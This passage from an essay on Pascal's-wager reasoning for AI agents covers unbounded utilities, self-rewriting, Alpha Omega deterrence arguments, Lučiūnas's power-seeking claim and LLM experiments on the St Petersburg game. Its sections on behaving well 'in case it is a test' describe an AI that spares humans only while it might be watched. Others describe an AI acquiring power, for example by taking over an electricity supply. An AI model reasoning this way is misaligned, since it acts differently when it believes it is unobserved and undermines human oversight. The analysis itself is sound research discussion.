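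Such an agent could ignore small probabilities and still avoid the money pump at the jar, because it would remember its first payment and refuse to make the second. It also would not need to rank every infinite gamble, so Christiano's proof would not show that it contradicts itself.

The weakness is that avoiding pointless losses is a very modest requirement. It restricts how an agent's choices fit together over time but barely restricts a choice the agent faces only once. An agent can meet the requirement by always stealing the cookie or by never stealing it.

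## What a superintelligent agent would do differently

Greater intelligence would improve the agent's probability estimates and make it aware of more possible gods. It would not set a lower bound on the agent's utilities, so the third premise of the cookie argument would still hold.

### Better probabilities

A superintelligent agent could probably estimate the likelihood ratio much better than human scholars can. It might work out how often societies without a god would come to believe in one, which the dispute over Norenzayan's theory has not settled. But a better estimate would not necessarily free it to take the cookie. Suppose it found that the ratio was only 1.05. If the theft-punishing god and the rival both have priors of 10⁻¹² and punishments of 10¹⁵, the balance in favour of leaving the cookie is

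(1.05 − 1) × 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ = 50

A ratio of 0.95 would favour taking it by about as much, so whether the agent steals would depend on the second decimal place of a historical estimate.

Observation would do less to improve the prior. If a god punished thieves only after death and otherwise left no trace, the agent would observe the same things as if there were no god. It would have to find a better argument for one prior over another. If it lowered the prior to 10⁻²⁰, the evidence from religious belief would raise the probability to 10⁻¹⁹. The agent could then ignore a punishment equivalent to losing 10¹⁵ cookies, but one equivalent to losing 10²⁰ would still carry an expected loss of 10 cookies.

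A more intelligent agent would also think of gods that no human has considered, and notice facts that were slight evidence of what those gods might want. It could not treat the unfamiliar gods on each side as equally probable, as humans can because they know less. In the earlier example, a difference of one part in a million between the two sides was enough to outweigh all the evidence from religion. The agent's choice might therefore be better informed than ours, but harder for us to predict.

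### Why intelligence does not supply a floor

According to Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, an agent can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. A superintelligent agent with unbounded utilities would understand the difficulties they cause, but whether it did anything about them would depend on its goals.

Suppose the agent considers rewriting itself so that no loss can count for more than 10⁶ cookies. The rewritten agent would steal the cookie. If the only god in question is the one that punishes theft, the present agent regards that theft as an expected loss of 10,000 cookies, so it doesn't rewrite itself.

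In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) makes a similar point about an AI that trains its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with consistent preferences must lack one of these, so it might pay to get A instead of C. The first AI prefers C, so from its point of view the successor would be paying for something worse. Making the successor consistent is therefore not clearly an improvement.

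This reasoning only works where the agent's present utility scale ranks the options. With endless gods on both sides, the scale may not rank either taking or leaving above the other, and then it may not rank the rewritten agent against the present one either. Such an agent might still adopt a floor for an unrelated reason, such as saving computing time.

### Threats that matter to the agent

Unlike people and animals, a machine that wants only paperclips has no reason to mind pain, so a god who wanted to deter it would have to threaten its supply of paperclips. Religious belief is very poor evidence for such a god, since the punishments believers describe are fire, remorse or a bad rebirth.

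Suppose the cookie is worth one paperclip to the machine, perhaps as fuel. Suppose also that a theft-punishing god, if it exists, has a one in a million chance of choosing to punish the machine by taking away 10¹⁵ paperclips. If the probability that the god exists is 10⁻¹¹, the probability of that punishment is 10⁻¹¹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁷. The expected loss is a hundredth of a paperclip, so the machine takes the cookie. But one in a million may be too low, because an omnipotent god would know what the machine cared about. At one in a thousand, the expected loss is 10 paperclips, so the machine leaves the cookie.

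An ordinary hell could also reduce the number of paperclips the machine makes, because it could not run a factory there. Turning the mass of the Earth into one-gram paperclips would produce about 6 × 10²⁷ of them. If the machine expected to do this, and the god would remove it immediately, a probability of 10⁻¹¹ would mean an expected loss of 6 × 10¹⁶ paperclips. But many believers expect the punishment to come after death, when the machine would have stopped making paperclips anyway, and a machine that never wore out might never be punished.

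The number of paperclips in the world also cannot fall below zero, so a machine that values each one equally has utilities that are bounded below, whether or not its designers thought about it. Its utilities have no upper bound, however, so it could still be swayed by the possibility of the generous god, who would create any number of paperclips for a machine that left the jar alone.

### How much inquiry is worth

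A human who was unsure about a cookie would not spend years on theology first. The agent might. Let the theft-punishing god have its posterior of 10⁻¹¹, the rival its probability of 10⁻¹², and both a punishment of 10¹⁵:

| What the agent does | Expected value in cookies |
|---|---|
| Takes the cookie now | −9,999 |
| Leaves the cookie now | −1,000 |
| Learns which god exists, if any, and then chooses | About 1 |

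An agent that knew the truth would avoid both punishments and nearly always get the cookie. Learning the truth is therefore worth about 1,001 cookies, and the agent should be willing to give up that many for it, even though the decision concerns only one cookie.

An investigation could be worth doing even if it is very unlikely to find anything. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of finding the rival god if that god exists, and never reports a god that isn't there. The chance that it finds the god is only 10⁻¹³. If it does, though, the agent would take the cookie and escape a loss of 10¹⁵, so the investigation is worth about 100 cookies.

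Research into the history of religion could be worth much less. The agent already intends to leave the cookie, so further evidence for the theft-punishing god would not change its choice. If the agent learned that the likelihood ratio was exactly 1, the gods would be tied again and it would gain only the cookie. To gain more, it would need evidence that made the rival god more probable than the theft-punishing one, which no investigation can provide if both gods hide perfectly.

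If the punishment stays at 10¹⁵ and each year of study means giving up one cookie, the agent would not commit itself to more than about 1,001 years. If punishments are unlimited, it may have no reason to stop. Suppose each further year has half the previous year's chance of finding a rival god, but the rivals it might find threaten punishments four times as bad. Each year is then worth twice as much as the year before. If the first year is worth a cookie, so is every later year, and the agent never stops studying.

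An agent that never finishes studying the question leaves the cookie in the jar, and a rival god might treat it the same as an agent that decided to leave it. But the agent can change its mind after leaving the cookie and not after eating it, which is some reason to leave it while the study continues. An agent with a floor of 10⁶ avoids this problem. With these two gods, knowing the truth would be worth only about a hundred-thousandth of a cookie to it, so it would take the cookie without further research.

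### Making an AI behave well through fear

Some people have hoped to use this kind of reasoning to make AI safe. The forum post *The Alpha Omega Theorem* proposes giving a future superintelligence, which it calls Beta Omega, an argument for being kind to humans. The argument is that an older, more powerful and benevolent superintelligence, Alpha Omega, may already dominate the universe. In the weak version this has a nonzero probability, and in the strong version it is more likely than not. The post reasons that opposing Alpha Omega would be futile, so Beta Omega should adopt its goals.

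The post gives three reasons to believe in Alpha. Beta is unlikely to be the first superintelligence anywhere. An earlier one would have had a head start, and might have travelled back in time or be running our universe as a simulation. And since humans still exist, they probably serve Alpha's purposes in some way.

The weak version of the "theorem" is almost certainly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because opposing Alpha is futile only if Alpha exists. For a small probability of Alpha's existence to make Beta behave well, Beta would have to weigh that probability against what it gave up, as the agent does at the jar. The paper also proposes that the prior for each religion could be proportional to its share of believers. Christians and Muslims make up 55 per cent of people, so their religions would get priors far above the running prior of one in a trillion. But the number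 of believers is a poor measure of probability if most of them got the belief from one another.

Critics in the comments on the post pointed out that nobody knows what Alpha wants. One argued that if Alpha is in charge, the world must already suit it. On this view, Beta should not kill humans, because they exist, but should not make them happy either, because many are miserable. The author replied that human life has been improving, and that the direction of change suggests what Alpha prefers. This is weak evidence at best, since many other species went extinct in the same period, and Beta was built in it too.

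Another commenter noted that we see no sign of a superintelligence acting in our part of the galaxy, so Alpha is either absent or indifferent to us. If Alpha will arrive only in billions of years, Beta could achieve a great deal before then. The commenter imagined a Beta that wanted to create suffering and could torture people until Alpha came. This Beta might also value its own punishment, and in that case a god who tortures thieves would give it a reason to steal.

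The author mainly wanted to persuade an AI not to hurt anyone, but also thought the improvement in human life would give the AI a reason to pursue human goals. When asked why a world with a benevolent ruler needed such a precaution, the author answered that people who believe in God still go to the doctor.

### Behaving well in case it is a test

A human programmer is a more plausible watcher. In the same discussion, a commenter suggests that an AI might give a small probability to being in a simulation that tests whether it would harm its creators. A paperclip maximiser might then spend 1 per cent of its resources on human goals to avoid being switched off. The commenter compares this to a paper by Bostrom in which the judge is a hypothetical alien superintelligence.

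The evidence here is better than it is for gods, because people really do test AI systems in artificial environments. The argument also needs no enormous punishment. The Earth receives only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's light, so an AI that wanted to collect all of it could spare the Earth at very little cost. If failing the test would cost the AI everything, it should spare humanity when

p − q > 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

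where p is the probability of a test that it fails by harming humans and q is the probability of one that it fails by sparing them. This is the rule from the cookie jar with a punishment only about 2.2 billion times the cost of obeying. An AI with bounded utilities could accept it.

As with Alpha, the difficulty is q. Another commenter on the post observed that the simulators might want a paperclip-making AI that human moral arguments cannot sway. They might also be studying history or entertaining themselves. If p and q are both about one in a million, the difference between them matters more than the lost sunlight unless they match to within one part in 2,200, and the AI would have to know which was larger.

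There is some reason to think that p is larger than q. People who build an AI usually want to survive it, so it would be odd for them to design a test that it could pass only by killing them. A test of efficiency would barely penalize an AI for sparing humans, since doing so would take only half a billionth of its sunlight. But sunlight may not be the AI's main loss. If leaving humans alive gave them a one in a million chance of defeating the AI, it would give up about a millionth of everything it hoped for by sparing them, and p would have to exceed q by at least that much to justify doing so.

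The threat must also matter to the AI. If it cares only about real paperclips, it loses nothing by being switched off in a simulation, unless passing the test would have let it make real ones. An AI that spared people only because it might be watched would have no reason to keep sparing them once it was sure it was unobserved.

### The possibility of an unknown goal

Donatas Lučiūnas, in a series of forum posts, reached the opposite conclusion from a similar starting point. He argues that an agent cannot be certain that there is no objective goal, meaning one it ought to pursue regardless of what its designers intended. Preparing for such a goal is worthwhile if it exists, and the agent loses nothing by preparing if it doesn't, because then, he holds, nothing the agent does has any value. Since the goal is unknown, the best preparation is to gain power, which would help with almost any goal.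 He concludes that every sufficiently intelligent agent would seek power, and that nobody could make one safe. He also appeals to the reasoning behind Pascal's mugging, arguing that an agent could not safely ignore the possibility of an infinitely valuable outcome unless it was certain that none existed.

The most important reply is that an objective goal need not matter to the agent. One critic imagined an AI whose utility function is whatever somebody has written in a letter on top of Mount Everest. That AI would have an excellent reason to climb the mountain, but an AI whose utility function counts paperclips would not, even if the letter existed and described the true purpose of life. Lučiūnas answers that an objective goal is by definition preferable to an assumed one. But if "preferable" means preferable by the agent's own standards, he is assuming that the agent would value an objective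 goal, which is what he needed to prove.

His decision table also seems wrong for an agent that already has a goal. If no objective goal exists, a paperclip maximiser still values paperclips, and it loses some of them if it spends its resources preparing for something else. To compare that loss with the possible gain, it would need a common scale for its own goal and the unknown one, and the argument does not provide such a scale. Leaving the second column without values does not help, because the expected utility of both acts is then undefined.

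There are rival goals, just as there are rival gods. The objective goal might be to do as little harm as possible, to use as few resources as possible, or not to prepare for anything. Lučiūnas accepts that opposite wagers can cancel, but thinks a reason to seek power remains because more power is always better. His critics reply that this is true only if gaining power requires no sacrifice, since an agent that has to give up something it wants may be better off without the extra power.

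A more modest version of his conclusion is easier to defend. Power is useful for most goals, so an agent that already has a goal will often have a reason to acquire power. For example, an agent that can never finish studying the gods would benefit from more computers and better instruments, and there is no obvious point at which it would have enough. It might take over an electricity supply to run them, even if it decided not to take the cookie.

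### Whether an advanced AI would maximise expected utility

The fourth premise of the cookie argument is that the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Many people expect this of advanced AI because of an argument that Bales traces to Steve Omohundro and Yudkowsky. On this argument, an agent that violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions is *exploitable*, meaning open to a money pump. A highly capable AI would not be exploitable, so it would behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

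Bales rejects this argument, beginning with the claim about exploitation. Philosophers have constructed money pumps against agents that violate any of three of the conditions, but not against those that violate continuity. In the nearest equivalent, an agent pays a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of some outcome, and would pay the same to avoid a 1 per cent chance, a 0.1 per cent chance, and so on. Each payment does reduce the agent's risk, though the pattern may look foolish.

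An AI that violated the continuity axiom might still be moved by weak evidence for a punishing god. Bales imagines an AI that promotes wellbeing and counts suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of it. The agent at the jar does the same when it gives up a cookie to avoid any chance of an everlasting hell. So even if advanced AI need not maximise expected utility, it might still refuse to steal the cookie.

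Such an AI wouldn't be easy to exploit either. Bales argues that if a stranger promised it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider whether accepting was the best way to spend £100 on getting infinite value, and it probably wouldn't be. The same reasoning applies to the cookie. With the numbers used in this example, leaving the cookie in the jar lowers the probability of punishment by 9 × 10⁻¹². If the agent could lower that probability more by selling the cookie and spending the money on research, it should steal the cookie to improve its chance of avoiding hell.

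Bales also doubts that advanced AI would avoid exploitation altogether. Company boards survive in competitive markets although majority voting can give them circular preferences. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. Inconsistent preferences do no harm unless somebody exploits them, and a swindler can use lies or threats instead. Full consistency takes a lot of computation, which might be better used for other tasks, such as understanding the stock market. Intelligence may even make consistency harder, because an agent that distinguishes more possibilities has more preferences to keep in order. Bales cites research suggesting that many animals come closer to satisfying the conditions for consistency than humans do.

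He concludes that training and competition will probably push AI towards expected utility maximisation, but not all the way. The push should be strongest in situations that the AI often meets, or where someone is likely to exploit it. That includes muggers, since anyone can type a Pascal's mugging into a chat window, but not silent gods. An AI might therefore learn to refuse muggers reliably and still have no settled way of dealing with the cookie.

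Finally, Bales argues that knowing an agent maximises expected utility isn't enough to predict what it will do. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Its preferences seem circular, but it could like bananas at one o'clock, carrots at two and apples at three. We could explain any behaviour at the jar just as easily. We can use the fourth premise to predict what the agent will do only if we also know what it values, and in particular whether anything limits how bad a loss can be.

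### Experiments on language models

The closest experiment to the cookie jar uses the St Petersburg game, whose expected winnings are infinite. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 language models for the most they would pay to play. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly with extended reasoning switched off, and had to answer with a single number. The researchers asked each model 10 times at temperature 0, where answers vary least, and 30 times at about 0.7, then took the median.

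| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Models making a finite bid | 25 of 28 | 26 of 28 |
| Median bid | $20 | $10 |
| Finite bids after calculating the expected value | 23 of 28 | 23 of 28 |
| Median bid after calculating it | $10 | $20 |

Most of the models therefore did not act on an infinite expected value, even when the prompt told them to work it out first. This may not show that they have bounded utilities or ignore small probabilities, because Huang and colleagues got a different result with a version that stops after 20 tosses and has an expected value of $21. At the higher temperature, they classified 26 of the 28 models as following that expected value, which in nearly every case should mean a bid of exactly $21.

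Many of the models must therefore have offered more for the shorter game than for the original. That preference makes no sense, because the original always pays at least as much and sometimes pays more. The models seem to use the expected value when it is finite and give a reasonable-sounding figure when it isn't.

The models' behaviour changed again when the researchers told them how much money they had. When the prompt gave them $100 or $10,000, the researchers classified 13 of the 28 models as bidding the full amount or making an infinite bid. In another version, the models had $10,000 and could play 100 times, so they could afford at most $100 a game, and about half bid that much. Adding "Imagine you are a human" lowered some bids but left most response patterns unchanged.

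This experiment offered hypothetical cash prizes, not punishments, so it is only indirect evidence about threats. Other studies use much smaller stakes. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) asks a model to price gambles that pay $100, $50 or nothing. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) concludes that language models, in learning human language, also picked up the habits described by prospect theory, a psychological account of how people actually choose. One of those habits is giving too much weight to small probabilities. A model with this habit would give an improbable god more weight than the calculation does.

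Developers may also deliberately teach models to follow expected value. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes instructions to choose the option with the higher expected value. In the worked example, the model can pay 50 for certain or accept a 20 per cent chance of losing 300. The expected losses are 50 and 60, so it should pay. A model that applied the same instructions at the jar would compare a certain loss of one cookie with an expected loss of 10,000. If the pattern in the St Petersburg experiment also holds for threats, a model might disregard the threat of an everlasting hell because the expected loss is infinite, but still leave the cookie because of the threat of a finite hell.
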